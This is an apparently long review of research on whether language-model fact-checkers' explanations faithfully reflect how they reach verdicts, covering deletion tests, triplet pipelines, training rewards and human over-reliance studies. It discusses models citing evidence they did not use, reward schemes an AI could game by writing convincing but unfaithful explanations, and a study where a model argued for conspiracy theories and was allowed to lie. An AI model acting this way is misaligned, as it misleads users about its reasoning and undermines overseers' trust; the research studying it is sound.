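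If the model answers "refuted" in the third row, the explanation matters too. The model might write, "The evidence gives Paris, but Curie was born in Warsaw." This openly relies on a fact from outside the evidence, which Wallat and colleagues' condition allows. A fact-checker would usually want this too, since the altered triplet is false. If the model instead writes "Refuted, because she was born in Warsaw" and cites the triplet that now gives Paris, the citation fails because the triplet doesn't support the verdict and the model evidently didn't take the birthplace from it.

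The replacement can also change how the model uses the evidence. A model might rely on the Warsaw triplet because it matches its training data, and disregard the Paris triplet because it conflicts with that data. The verdict "Refuted" in the third row would then understate how much the model used the original evidence. Telling the model to use only the triplets, as Upadhyay and colleagues did, reduces this problem. Choosing people who don't appear in the training data also helps, because the replacement then conflicts with that data no more than the original does.

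The experimenter also has to alter every triplet that reveals the answer. If the experimenter overlooks (Marie Curie, country of birth, Poland), a model that answers "refuted" may have based its answer on that triplet.

The test works with verdict-first replies too, because the triplet is in the prompt from the start.

### Why memory makes citations weak evidence

With the triplets, GPT-4.1-mini gave correct, fully cited replies to 252 FactKG claims. It had also judged 203 of these (about 80%) correctly from the claim alone. It may still have used the triplets when it had them, and some of its claim-only answers were presumably lucky guesses. But we would expect a correct verdict with a relevant citation whether or not the model used the triplets.

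A simple calculation gives an idea of how little such a reply tells us. Let *u* be the probability, before seeing the reply, that the model uses the evidence for a given claim. Let *a* be its accuracy when it uses the evidence and *m* its accuracy when it doesn't. If the model cites a relevant triplet either way, then after a correct verdict

p(used the evidence | correct verdict) = *a* × *u* ÷ [*a* × *u* + *m* × (1 − *u*)]

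The better a model is at judging claims without evidence, the less we can tell from its citations about whether it used any. Suppose that *u* is 50% and *a* is 95%. If the model knows nothing about the subject and guesses among three labels, *m* is about 33% and the probability rises from 50% to 74%. If *m* is 75%, the probability rises only to 56%, and if *m* is 95%, it stays at 50%.

Ghafoor and colleagues found an extreme case when they also asked for verdicts on the 84 false claims without giving the models any evidence. Every model caught more of the false claims this way than when it was given the study or selected passages from it. GPT-5 caught 84.9% without evidence and at most 74.6% with it, while Claude Opus 4.7 caught 76.6% without evidence and at most 48.0% with it.

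These claims misrepresent real studies, so a model that reads the study may accept the claim because parts of the study resemble it. The models may also be inclined to reject health claims that sound suspicious, which would raise their scores on a test with no true claims, and their training data may have included the expert reviews. Whatever the reason, a correct verdict that cites the study is poor evidence that the model used the study to reach it.

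### Measuring the effect of each piece of evidence

The deletion test can cover a whole list of evidence if a program removes many different combinations of items and records how the verdict changes. Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, did this for five fact-checking systems, including prompted versions of Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, turn the results into a score for each item, so that

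prediction ≈ sum of the contributions of the evidence + intercept

The intercept is the part of the prediction that no piece of evidence accounts for. In an invented example, a model gives "refuted" a probability of 0.85 for the Curie claim with no evidence and 0.97 whenever the Warsaw triplet is present. The prize triplets make no difference. The intercept is therefore 0.85, and the Warsaw triplet contributes 0.12. For a similar claim about an obscure chemist, the probability might be 0.40 without the birthplace triplet and 0.95 with it, so that triplet would contribute 0.55.

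Removing combinations of items also helps when pieces of evidence overlap. If two triplets both reveal that Curie was born in Warsaw, deleting either one may not change the model's output, but deleting both might. Bussotti and colleagues point out that the intercept can't be read as the effect of the claim's wording, because it also includes the effect of facts the model learned in training and any general bias towards one label.

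They found that these scores often identified the relevant evidence better than the systems' own explanations did. But human annotators had marked which evidence was relevant, and their judgments are closer to a measure of whether the evidence supports the verdict than of whether the system used it. If a system bases its verdict on an irrelevant sentence, an accurate account of its behaviour should give that sentence a high score, but a test of relevance would count this as an error. An experimenter could instead test whether a model used the triplets it cites by comparing them with the ones whose removal changes its verdict most.

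## Can the explanation be made the real basis of the verdict?

Developers can test a finished system by deleting triplets and recording what changes. They can also try to build faithfulness in, either by computing the verdict from the explanation, which then has to be its basis, or by training a model to write explanations that match its behaviour.

### Computing the verdict from triplets

Yuan and Vlachos (2023), in *Zero-Shot Fact-Checking with Semantic Triples and Knowledge Graphs*, describe a system that reaches its verdict in three steps:

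1. A program extracts triplets from the claim and from the evidence.
2. An entailment model compares each claim triplet with each evidence triplet. The system discards labels with low probabilities and uses the rest to label the claim triplet "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info".
3. A fixed rule combines the labels. One "refuted" triplet makes the whole claim "refuted". If there is none, one "not enough info" triplet makes the claim "not enough info". Otherwise the claim is "supported".

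For the claim "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes and was born in Paris", the first step should produce two triplets, (Marie Curie, won, two Nobel Prizes) and (Marie Curie, was born in, Paris). The entailment model should refute the second based on the Warsaw triplet, and the rule then refutes the whole claim, regardless of the first triplet's label.

The third step is faithful by construction, because a few lines of code compute the verdict from the labels alone. Anyone can change a label and watch the verdict change. A tendency to reject claims containing "and" can't affect this step.

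The first two steps are still opaque. The extraction program might drop the word "two", and the system would then check a weaker claim than the one it received. The entailment model might refute the Paris triplet because of the Warsaw triplet, or because of something it learned in training. It doesn't explain its labels, so readers still can't tell how it judged each triplet. They do know which part of the claim decided the verdict, and can check that part themselves.

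A verdict can also depend on an unstated premise. Yuan and Vlachos trained another model to predict triplets that the evidence implies but the extraction program missed. One claim was that Ron Underwood reviewed the film *The Adventures of Pluto Nash*. The evidence named him as the film's director, and when the extra model supplied that triplet, the system changed its verdict from "not enough info" to "refuted", which matches the dataset's label. But this verdict depends on the premise that a film's director doesn't review it. That premise isn't in the list of triplets, and it is much less certain than the rule that a person has only one birthplace.

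Free text can replace the triplets. *EX-FEVER* (2023) is a dataset of over 60,000 claims that each need two or three linked facts. In its baseline system, one model summarises the retrieved documents and a second gives a verdict from the claim and the summary, so evidence that the summary omits can't affect the verdict. However, the first model was trained on human explanations that point out the error in a refuted claim and state that information is missing for an undecided one. A summary in that style already reveals the verdict, so the second model may only be recognising the phrasing while the first makes the real decision.

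### What splitting does to accuracy

Yuan and Vlachos compared their system with the same entailment model used without triplets, and with systems trained on FEVER. FEVER-Symmetric is a version designed to remove wording that gives away the label, and FEVER 2.0 contains claims that people wrote to fool trained systems. These are the accuracy figures:

| System | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | FEVER 2.0 | Climate-FEVER |
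|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on FEVER | 80.24 | 75.9 | 63.4 | 38.78 |
| Entailment model alone | 58.12 | 78.94 | 70.38 | 44.37 |
| Entailment model with triplets | 61.30 | 79.78 | 73.34 | 46.71 |

The last figure in the first row comes from a different trained system. Triplets raised accuracy by 0.8 to 3.2 points. The triplet system also beat the trained systems on every dataset except FEVER itself, but the entailment model alone did too, so triplets explain little of that advantage.

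A program can express more than a list of triplets, because one step can use the result of another. To check "AIDAstella was built by a company in Papenburg", a program can first find the builder and then check where it is based. *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (2023) tested this with a system called ProgramFC, which used FLAN-T5, an early Google model, to carry out the steps. ProgramFC did better on all four datasets than FLAN-T5 did checking whole claims directly. On HOVER claims that need four facts, the improvement was 14.9% when the system was given the right evidence and 6.7% when it had to search for it.

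Stronger models seem to gain much less from splitting claims. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 divide claims into single facts and counted a claim as supported only if the document supported every fact. Across ten models, the average score changed by −0.2 to +0.5 points. GPT-5.2's score fell from 86.1 to 85.9. These models can evidently do most of the comparison without help, so the main reason to split a claim now is to show which part decided the verdict. The way a claim is split still matters, since one model's score fell by 27.6 points with the six fixed slots that Dey and Collomosse tried.

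### How errors in the parts add up

Suppose a claim has five parts, and a system judges each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that it judges all five correctly is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If the claim is true, all five judgments must be right, because one mistake is enough to produce "refuted" or "not enough info". The system would therefore get only 77% of such claims right.

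False claims suffer much less. Suppose one of the five parts is false, and the only labels are "supported" and "refuted". The system misses the error only if it accepts the false part and also accepts all four true parts. The probability of a correct verdict is

1 − 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.96

All five judgments are correct only 77% of the time, so about 19% of replies would reach the right verdict with at least one wrong judgment. In about 1% of all replies, the system would accept the false part and refute the claim only because it had wrongly rejected a true part. The system can therefore be highly accurate on refuted claims even when many of its explanations contain errors.

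Yuan and Vlachos found that their system worked best when it required a much higher probability to call a triplet refuted than to call it supported. They explain that the higher bar helps because one refuted triplet refutes the whole claim.

This setting doesn't help when the evidence for a true part is spread over several triplets. For the true claim "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes and was born in Warsaw", one evidence triplet gives the physics prize and another the chemistry prize, but neither shows that she won two. Because the system compares triplets in pairs, it would probably answer "not enough info". It has the same difficulty with the version about Paris, but the Warsaw triplet still produces the correct verdict.

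Real errors are rarely independent. A model that misreads a passage may misjudge every part of the claim that depends on it, and many claims have only one or two parts. This may be why Si and colleagues found no loss as large as the calculated one.

### Verdicts from quotations that code has checked

A system can also compute its verdict from quotations. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a procedure called the Tribunal, in which language models fill several roles:

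1. Two proposers each put forward findings, which consist of quotations and a statement that they support or refute the claim.
2. Code checks that every quotation appears in the passage it cites.
3. An auditor reads the quotations without knowing what the proposers said about them, and decides what they establish.
4. Code admits a finding only if the auditor agrees with the proposer and the finding passes some further rules.
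5. If the admitted findings all point the same way, code issues a certificate with that verdict. If code admits no finding, the Tribunal abstains.

The test used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims from fact-checking organisations. There were 105 supported claims, 105 refuted ones, 45 without enough information and 45 with conflicting evidence. Every procedure received the same passages for a claim, which mixed the annotators' evidence with items written for other claims. With Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model, in every role, these were the results:

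| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, asked once | 186 | 3,754 |
| The same judge asked five times, majority verdict | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 |
| Judge, with certificates replacing its verdicts | 195 | about 21,000 |

The Tribunal issued 166 certificates, of which 130 (78%) had the right label. It abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the single judge got right. The study scores an abstention as "not enough info", which was correct 34 times. Two hearings failed. On its own, the Tribunal got 22 verdicts right that the judge got wrong, and 44 wrong that the judge got right.

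When certificates replaced the judge's verdicts, and the judge's verdict stood wherever there was an abstention, 16 wrong verdicts were corrected and 7 correct ones were overturned. Pavlíček and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that certificates would overturn at most 2 in 100 correct verdicts. The actual rate was 3.8 in 100 here, and up to 5.1 with other combinations of models. The net gain of 9 claims could be due to chance, and five readings by the same judge did equally well for about the same cost. The case for using the Tribunal therefore has to rest on the record it leaves.

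That record accurately shows how code combined the findings, and it can also show why the procedure failed. One claim put tourism at 24% of Kenya's GDP, while the evidence gave figures of 8.2%, 10% and 10.9%. In a version of the Tribunal with a 27B model, the proposers and the auditor agreed that the figures refuted the claim, but a rule rejected the comparison because the claim didn't specify a period, so the Tribunal abstained. A developer can find and change that rule, but can't trace a single judge's mistake to a line of code in the same way.

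The auditor's judgment is still opaque, and it largely determines the outcome. Versions of the Tribunal with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, even with different proposers. Versions with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes reached the same outcome on only 72% to 75%. Using a larger auditor, or one from another company's family of models, didn't make the certificates more reliable.

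A certificate can also accurately record a bad reason. In a second test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the annotators' evidence and left only items written for other claims. The Tribunal still issued 38 certificates for the 300 claims, while the single judge gave 43 decided verdicts. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The proposers quoted an irrelevant passage about a prank website called React 365, the auditor took it to mean that the claim came from that website, and code certified the claim as refuted on that basis.

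The study scored only the labels, so nobody knows how many of the 130 correct certificates are based on good findings. In an earlier experiment with 100 claims, Pavlíček and colleagues found that two of the three verdicts corrected by certificates relied on faulty reasoning. The newer results also come from compressed open models with reasoning switched off. The prompts were developed with the 9B model, and this may be one reason the 27B judge, which declined to decide much more often, got only 156 claims right.

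### Training explanations to fit the right verdict

Most systems still let a model produce the verdict directly. Developers can then try to improve the explanation through training, but the result depends on which property of the explanation the training rewards.

Kong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *REFLEX*, changed a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. They first fine-tuned a model on claims from fact-checking sites. Each target reply gave the verdict, then a human-written explanation. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the training claims and selected those that only one model judged correctly. They used the activations on these claims to calculate steering vectors, lists of numbers that shift a model's output when added to its activations. They chose the vector that most increased the probability of the correct verdict. They also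 used it to remove passages from the explanations whose activations pointed in the opposite direction.

On RAW-FC, steering raised Llama 2 7B's macro-F1 from 60.59 to 64.99, using 465 selected examples. Qwen 3 8B gained about 1 point. The effect of steering evidently depends on which dataset the vector comes from. On LIAR-RAW, with its six labels merged into three, the best result was a rise from 43.05 to 50.59, using a vector calculated on RAW-FC. Vectors from LIAR-RAW itself made no difference there, and when Kong and colleagues applied them to RAW-FC, scores fell by 13 points for Llama and 17 for Qwen.

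Fine-tuning on explanations appeared to help far more than steering. On RAW-FC, Qwen scored 58.35 after training on verdicts with explanations and 41.67 after training on verdicts alone. Qwen gave its verdict first in both cases, so writing the explanation couldn't have caused the gain. Seo and colleagues' results also suggest that training on explanations can help a model that doesn't write one first. The size of the gap is doubtful, however, because training on verdicts alone lowered both Qwen's and Llama's scores.

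Kong and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the explanations. With Llama on RAW-FC, steering lowered the "misleadingness" rating from 1.90 to 1.79 and raised the soundness rating from 4.82 to 4.83. They describe this as better faithfulness, by which they mean agreement with the context, including the verdict. They didn't test whether the explanations report what produced the verdicts. The results therefore show somewhat more coherent and plausible explanations, but a model could get the same ratings by making a better case for a verdict it had reached on another basis. Trimming an explanation could even make it a less accurate account of how the model reached the verdict, if it removes a passage about a doubt that affected the verdict.

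Si and colleagues included the quality of the explanation in the training reward. They trained FaithLens, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, to decide whether a document supports a claim. Its reply contains step-by-step reasoning, then an explanation for the user, then the verdict. The training began with examples written by a DeepSeek model, which Si and colleagues filtered from about 52,000 to 28,000. One filter kept an explanation only if it made the correct label more probable for the model they were training. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

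R = R(verdict) + R(explanation) + R(format)

Each term is 1 or 0. The verdict term is 1 if the verdict is correct, and the format term is 1 if the reply has the required form. The explanation term is 1 if an untrained copy of Llama 3.1 8B gives the correct label after receiving the document, the claim and the explanation.

FaithLens reached an average macro-F1 of 86.4 on 12 datasets, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2. Without the explanation reward it scored 85.7, less than a point lower. The reward had a larger effect on the explanations, which GPT-4.1 rated for readability, helpfulness and informativeness. The average rating was 90.4 with the reward and 84.7 without it. These ratings cover only claims that the fact-checking model judged correctly.

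The reward measures how well an explanation leads a second model to the correct label. This favours clear, convincing explanations, and perhaps ones that draw on the right evidence. The reward does not measure what caused FaithLens's own verdict. Suppose FaithLens rejects the Curie claim because of the word "and", then explains that she was born in Warsaw. The explanation would probably lead the second model to "refuted", and FaithLens would receive the full reward. FaithLens might also get the explanation reward just by stating the answer, if the second model copies it.

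The reward can even favour an unfaithful explanation over a faithful one. If FaithLens gives the wrong verdict but its explanation leads the second model to the right one, the explanation still earns its point, although it contradicts the verdict. A faithful account of the faulty reasoning would probably earn nothing. Mayne and colleagues' prediction tests avoid this problem because a second model has to predict the first model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

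### Training a model to report what changed its answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, make a similar objection to MARIO, an earlier method that also rewarded explanations for leading an outside judge to the correct answer. They turned the planted-cue test into a training reward instead. They added a word or a phrase to a question and recorded two things:

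- Influence, *I*, is 1 if the addition changed the model's answer and 0 if it did not.
- Mention, *M*, is 1 if the explanation mentions the addition and 0 if it does not.

The reward is 1 when *M* = *I* and 0 otherwise. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. With "secretly" added, the model answers that Jordan wants to take credit, so the explanation should mention "secretly". If the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should have left the word out.

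Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on questions about entailment and social situations, not on fact-checking. They added text to the questions, sometimes a single word like "secretly" and sometimes an opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A. The addition had changed the model's answer in half of the examples, so a model that always mentioned it would score no higher than one that never did.

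They measured success by the correlation between *I* and *M*, which is 0 if mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 if they match perfectly. For added words, training raised it from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. If errors were equally common in both halves of the data, the explanation would handle the added word correctly in a share *a* of cases, with

correlation = 2*a* − 1

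The figures would then correspond to about 77% and 70%, compared with the 50% that ignoring influence would give. The paper reports correlations of 0.664 and 0.607 for added opinions. It prints the same two numbers for another test, in which models answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether the addition had changed their answer, so one pair may be a mistake.

In that other test, models that had learned to answer the yes-or-no question still rarely mentioned the addition in their explanations, so a model can apparently learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it.

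Of the three training methods, only this one rewards faithfulness in the sense of reporting what affected the answer. The improvement is evidence of better disclosure, but it has limits. Cheah and colleagues recorded influence before training and didn't update the records. As training changed the models, their answers might have moved towards the old records, which would raise the score without better disclosure. The explanations also became shorter, and the researchers didn't measure whether the models' answers became less accurate.

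A model could also earn the reward by learning which kinds of words usually change answers, without detecting what changed its answer in the case at hand. This would explain why the skill mostly failed to transfer between added words and added opinions. Llama showed a small effect in one direction, with a correlation of 0.178, and Qwen showed none. Mentioning a word is also a weak form of disclosure, because an explanation that repeats "Jordan secretly stayed late" earns the reward even if it never connects the added word to the answer.

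In fact-checking, the same reward could apply to cited triplets. An experimenter would delete a triplet and reward the model for citing it only if the deletion changes the verdict. For an obscure chemist, this would encourage the model to cite the birthplace that determined the verdict. For Marie Curie, a model that has memorized her birthplace would answer "refuted" with or without the Warsaw triplet, so the reward would train it not to cite the one triplet that readers need to check the verdict. Training for faithfulness would have to let the model cite evidence for the reader and state separately that it had already memorized the answer.

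## Do explanations help people catch wrong verdicts?

A reader checking whether Curie was born in Warsaw may not care how the model works. This reader cares about their own accuracy after reading the explanation, which can differ from the model's accuracy. If a model judges 90% of claims correctly and the reader accepts every verdict, the reader is also right on 90% of claims but catches none of the model's errors.

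Over-reliance means accepting a wrong verdict because its explanation is convincing. To measure it, an experimenter has to know what readers would have decided without the explanation, since some would have made the same mistake anyway.

### Convincing explanations for wrong verdicts

An early controlled experiment comes from Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (a different Si from the FaithLens paper). They had 80 online workers judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia to fool other people. One group saw only the claims, a second also saw ten Wikipedia passages per claim, and a third saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete. This table shows how often readers were right:

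| What readers saw | All claims | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Claim and passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Claim and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Overall, the explanations helped about as much as the passages, and readers needed 1.01 minutes per claim instead of 2.53. But when ChatGPT was wrong, readers who saw its explanations made the same mistake 65% of the time, compared with 51% for readers without any help. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones. A common reason they gave for agreeing was that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages.

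ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so readers would have done slightly better by accepting every one. At the rates in the table, readers of 100 explanations would reject about 8 of the 22 wrong verdicts but also about 10 of the 78 correct ones. They used their own judgement, but didn't tell good explanations from bad ones well enough to improve on the model's accuracy.

No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the verdict itself. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two later papers, by Palta and colleagues (2026) and Fan and colleagues (2026), which also found that people often consider a model's explanation persuasive even when its prediction is wrong.

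### Error verifiability

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, separate the effect of the explanation from that of the answer. They define error verifiability as how well a justification enables a rater to judge whether an answer is correct. A rater first judges each answer without the justification, which sorts the answers into four groups: wrong answers that the rater accepted, wrong answers that the rater rejected, right answers that the rater rejected, and right answers that the rater accepted. The score is

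*v* = ¼ (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄)

where each term is the share of one group that a rater judges correctly with the justification. A rater who accepts everything scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5, even if nearly all the answers are right.

Most of the raters were language models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). To check whether they were a reasonable substitute for people, Zhu and colleagues had 19 students judge answers to 40 competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. The difference is about four judgements out of roughly 150 in each condition, so it could easily be chance, but the justifications showed no sign of helping.

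The models agreed moderately well with the students (Cohen's kappa was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The students judged only maths, so the results for factual questions depend entirely on the model raters. These are the results for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The last four columns give the percentage of answers that raters judged correctly when they saw the justification.

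| Model that answered | Its accuracy | Wrong answers first accepted | Wrong answers first rejected | Right answers first rejected | Right answers first accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 56.3 | 47.9 | 84.4 | 40.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.4 | 32.9 | 65.7 | 58.3 | 94.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.1 | 16.6 | 35.3 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3 | 5.2 | 27.5 | 93.2 | 99.5 |

With DeepSeek-V3's justifications, raters accepted nearly all the right answers. They also accepted most of the wrong ones, including 72.5% of those they had rejected when they saw the answer alone. Part of this reversal may come from the procedure, because raters reasoned briefly before judging an answer alone but had to reply at once when they saw the justification. Zhu and colleagues chose these settings because these settings best matched the students.

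That difference applied to every model in the table, so it doesn't explain why raters caught far more of OLMo2's errors. The other models may have written more persuasive explanations. But stronger models also tend to make their errors on harder questions, where a wrong answer is harder to spot whatever the explanation.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that training a model on preferences between replies makes its wrong answers more convincing. For Tulu 3.1 8B on school maths problems, this training lowered the share of initially accepted wrong answers that raters caught from 71.7% to 60.2%. But it also raised the model's accuracy from 65.9% to 82.2%, so the errors that remained may have been harder ones.

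### Which rewrites helped

Zhu and colleagues also rewrote justifications while keeping the answers fixed. Numbered steps, formal wording and shorter text lowered the score on the school maths problems for all three models, and had mixed effects elsewhere. Making the least confident justifications sound uncertain usually changed the score by less than 0.02. The models' confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong, and making every justification sound uncertain worked about as well.

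Two methods that added information did better. In one, "reflect-and-rephrase", a model compares a justification with other answers to the same question, then rewrites it to show where they disagree. This raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083 on maths but didn't reliably help with factual questions. One likely reason is that a calculation can be checked for consistency, while several answers to a factual question may repeat the same false fact.

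For factual questions, "oracle-rephrase" splits the justification into separate claims and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each one. The rewritten text has a note beside any claim Claude marked as incorrect or unverifiable. The score rose for all three models, by 0.045 to 0.086 on MMLU and by 0.026 to 0.069 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that models often answer with common misconceptions. On MMLU, raters caught 50.9% of the wrong Llama 3.1 8B answers they had first accepted, up from 29.3%.

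This method is a second fact-check by a stronger model, with notes that show the reader where a problem might be. A fact-checking system could use it only if it had a more reliable checker, and using that checker's verdict might then work better.

### Graphs, plans and plain text

Numbered steps didn't help model raters, but this is weak evidence about how layout affects people, because a language model doesn't get tired of reading a long paragraph. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested layout with 125 participants. Each participant reviewed ten explanations of maths problems in one of four formats, judged whether each explanation was correct, and identified the faulty step if it wasn't.

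| Format | Error detection | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 60 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 60 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 |

The graph beat plain text by 12.1 points, but interactive text also beat it by 7.1. The interactive versions added colours, a summary of the problem and buttons for stepping through the reasoning, so only the remaining 5 points can reflect the graph itself. The graph's points and arrows represent numbers and calculations, so it is only loosely similar to a graph of facts about Marie Curie. Also, 450 of the 500 explanations in the study's pool contained a planted error, whereas readers of a fact-checker that is usually right have less reason to stay alert.

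Structured text without these visual aids had less consistent effects in Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*. They recruited 50 participants through university classes and compared explanations in six text formats, all written by GPT-5 and none using triplets or graphs. The tasks were school maths, factual questions that combine several sources, and logic puzzles. Some explanations contained one planted error, and participants had to say which step was wrong, if any.

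| Format | Noticed a planted error | Located it, when they named a step | False alarms on correct reasoning | Chose it as most helpful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 22% |
| Several attempts and a vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 26% |
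| Series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 22% |
| Reusable template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 14% |

Participants noticed almost every planted error in every format. The formats differed mainly in how easily people could locate the error. People did this much better with plain reasoning than with a plan followed by a solution, although more of them preferred the plan. Lim and colleagues conclude that simpler reasoning helps people check better. But people located errors almost as well with the series of smaller questions, and they did poorly with the direct answer, the simplest format. Plain reasoning and the more structured formats differed by only two or three false alarms, which could be chance.

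Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, so what they learned from one version could help with the next. This may be why they noticed so many errors.

Lim and colleagues recorded how long participants took but do not report the times. They measured confidence only with a survey question at the end, which asked which format made people most confident when deciding whether to trust the reasoning. The plan got 16 of the 50 votes, the smaller questions 15 and plain reasoning 4. Few participants, therefore, felt most confident with the format that best helped people locate errors.

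### TripleCheck

Neither layout study tested triplets. *TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025) describes a system that shows them to readers. It checks another AI system's biomedical answers without changing them. GPT-4.1 and a separate extraction program divide an answer into triplets, and the system compares each one with the documents behind the answer and with a biomedical knowledge graph. It then marks the triplet as supported by both sources, only one, or neither, and flags contradictions.

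For example, the answer "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases blood levels of homocysteine" becomes (vitamin B12 deficiency, increases, homocysteine levels). In one test case, the supplied text didn't support this claim but the graph did. A reader could then see that the answer needed a better source, whereas an ordinary "unsupported" label might have suggested that the answer was false.

Splitting a claim can lose the link between its parts, as with Curie's 1903 prize. One claim in the paper is that a protein represses RhoA, another protein, in response to SRC activation. TripleCheck splits this into two triplets: the protein inhibits RhoA, and SRC activation induces the protein. A reader could confirm both without learning whether the protein represses RhoA in response to SRC activation.

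González and colleagues tested the accuracy of the system's labels on SciFact, where it reached an F1 score of 0.70. Other systems that had not trained on SciFact scored between 0.40 and 0.79. The evidence about readers comes from one biomedical researcher, who reviewed 30 claims with their triplets, filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview. The researcher found the breakdown clearer and said it let readers accept the supported parts and investigate the rest.

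This feedback can't show whether triplets made the researcher more accurate, faster or better at judging when to be confident, because there was no comparison group. González and colleagues plan to measure all three by comparing people with and without TripleCheck. Their study should also test whether "supported" labels lead to over-reliance, a risk suggested by the interview. When only the graph supported a claim, the researcher assumed that the retrieved documents had a gap, and so treated the graph as more trustworthy. But the graph may contain errors, because programs built it by extracting facts from papers, patents and clinical trial records.

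### Can an unfaithful explanation still be useful?

If a model rejects the claim about Curie because it contains "and", then cites the Warsaw triplet, its explanation is unfaithful. A reader can still confirm that the claim is false by looking up Curie's birthplace in an independent source, because that check doesn't depend on the model's real reason. On this view, an explanation is like a lawyer's argument, which can point a judge to good evidence regardless of what the lawyer believes.

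Herrewijnen and colleagues defend part of this view, arguing that people should treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate. They suggest that a medical model could present evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. But they also write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". The two positions are compatible if the doctor acts only on evidence that she has checked herself.

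One reply is that readers seldom check. If readers otherwise accept every verdict, and checking always reveals the truth, then

reader's accuracy = *m* + *c* × (1 − *m*)

where *m* is the model's accuracy and *c* the share of verdicts that readers check. With a model that is right 78% of the time, checking one verdict in ten raises readers' accuracy only to 80.2%.

The experiments here don't measure how often people check sources in ordinary use. Lim and colleagues asked participants whether they would verify the reasoning before a real decision, on a scale from 1 ("definitely") to 5 ("would not"). The average was 1.84 for direct answers and between 2.30 and 2.64 for the other formats. People said they would probably check, but they were less inclined to when they had more reasoning to read. Citing Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), Lim and colleagues say that users verify only when it is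 easy enough. Triplets may help because a reader can look up one birthplace much faster than they can check a long argument.

Checking the cited evidence doesn't reveal what the explanation left out. Suppose a parish register gives an obscure chemist's birthplace as Warsaw and her passport gives it as Kraków. A model rejects the claim that she was born in Kraków and cites only the register. A reader who checks the register will find Warsaw listed there, but won't learn about the passport, which might have changed their mind. A faithful explanation would mention the passport if it had affected the model's decision, but not if the model had overlooked it. To catch that omission, the reader would need to search separately for contrary evidence.

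A one-sided case can persuade people whether it is right or wrong. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The model was told to argue either for or against the theory and was allowed to lie. It could move average belief substantially in both directions. Arguing against the theory had no consistent advantage, although it produced more of the large changes. Later corrections reversed the effect of arguing for the theory. The study tested conversations rather than explanations of a verdict, and a check might have exposed some of the false claims.

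A fact-checking system could present both sides from the start. In their 2023 experiment, Si and colleagues showed another group of readers two ChatGPT explanations for each claim, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. To argue against it, ChatGPT counted proposals for future missions as visits and said that having 14 moons contradicted "more than 13". A careful reader could see that this argument was weak. The two-sided explanations reduced over-reliance, but readers were no more accurate with them than with the Wikipedia passages alone. Adding a one-sided explanation to the passages did not make readers more accurate either.
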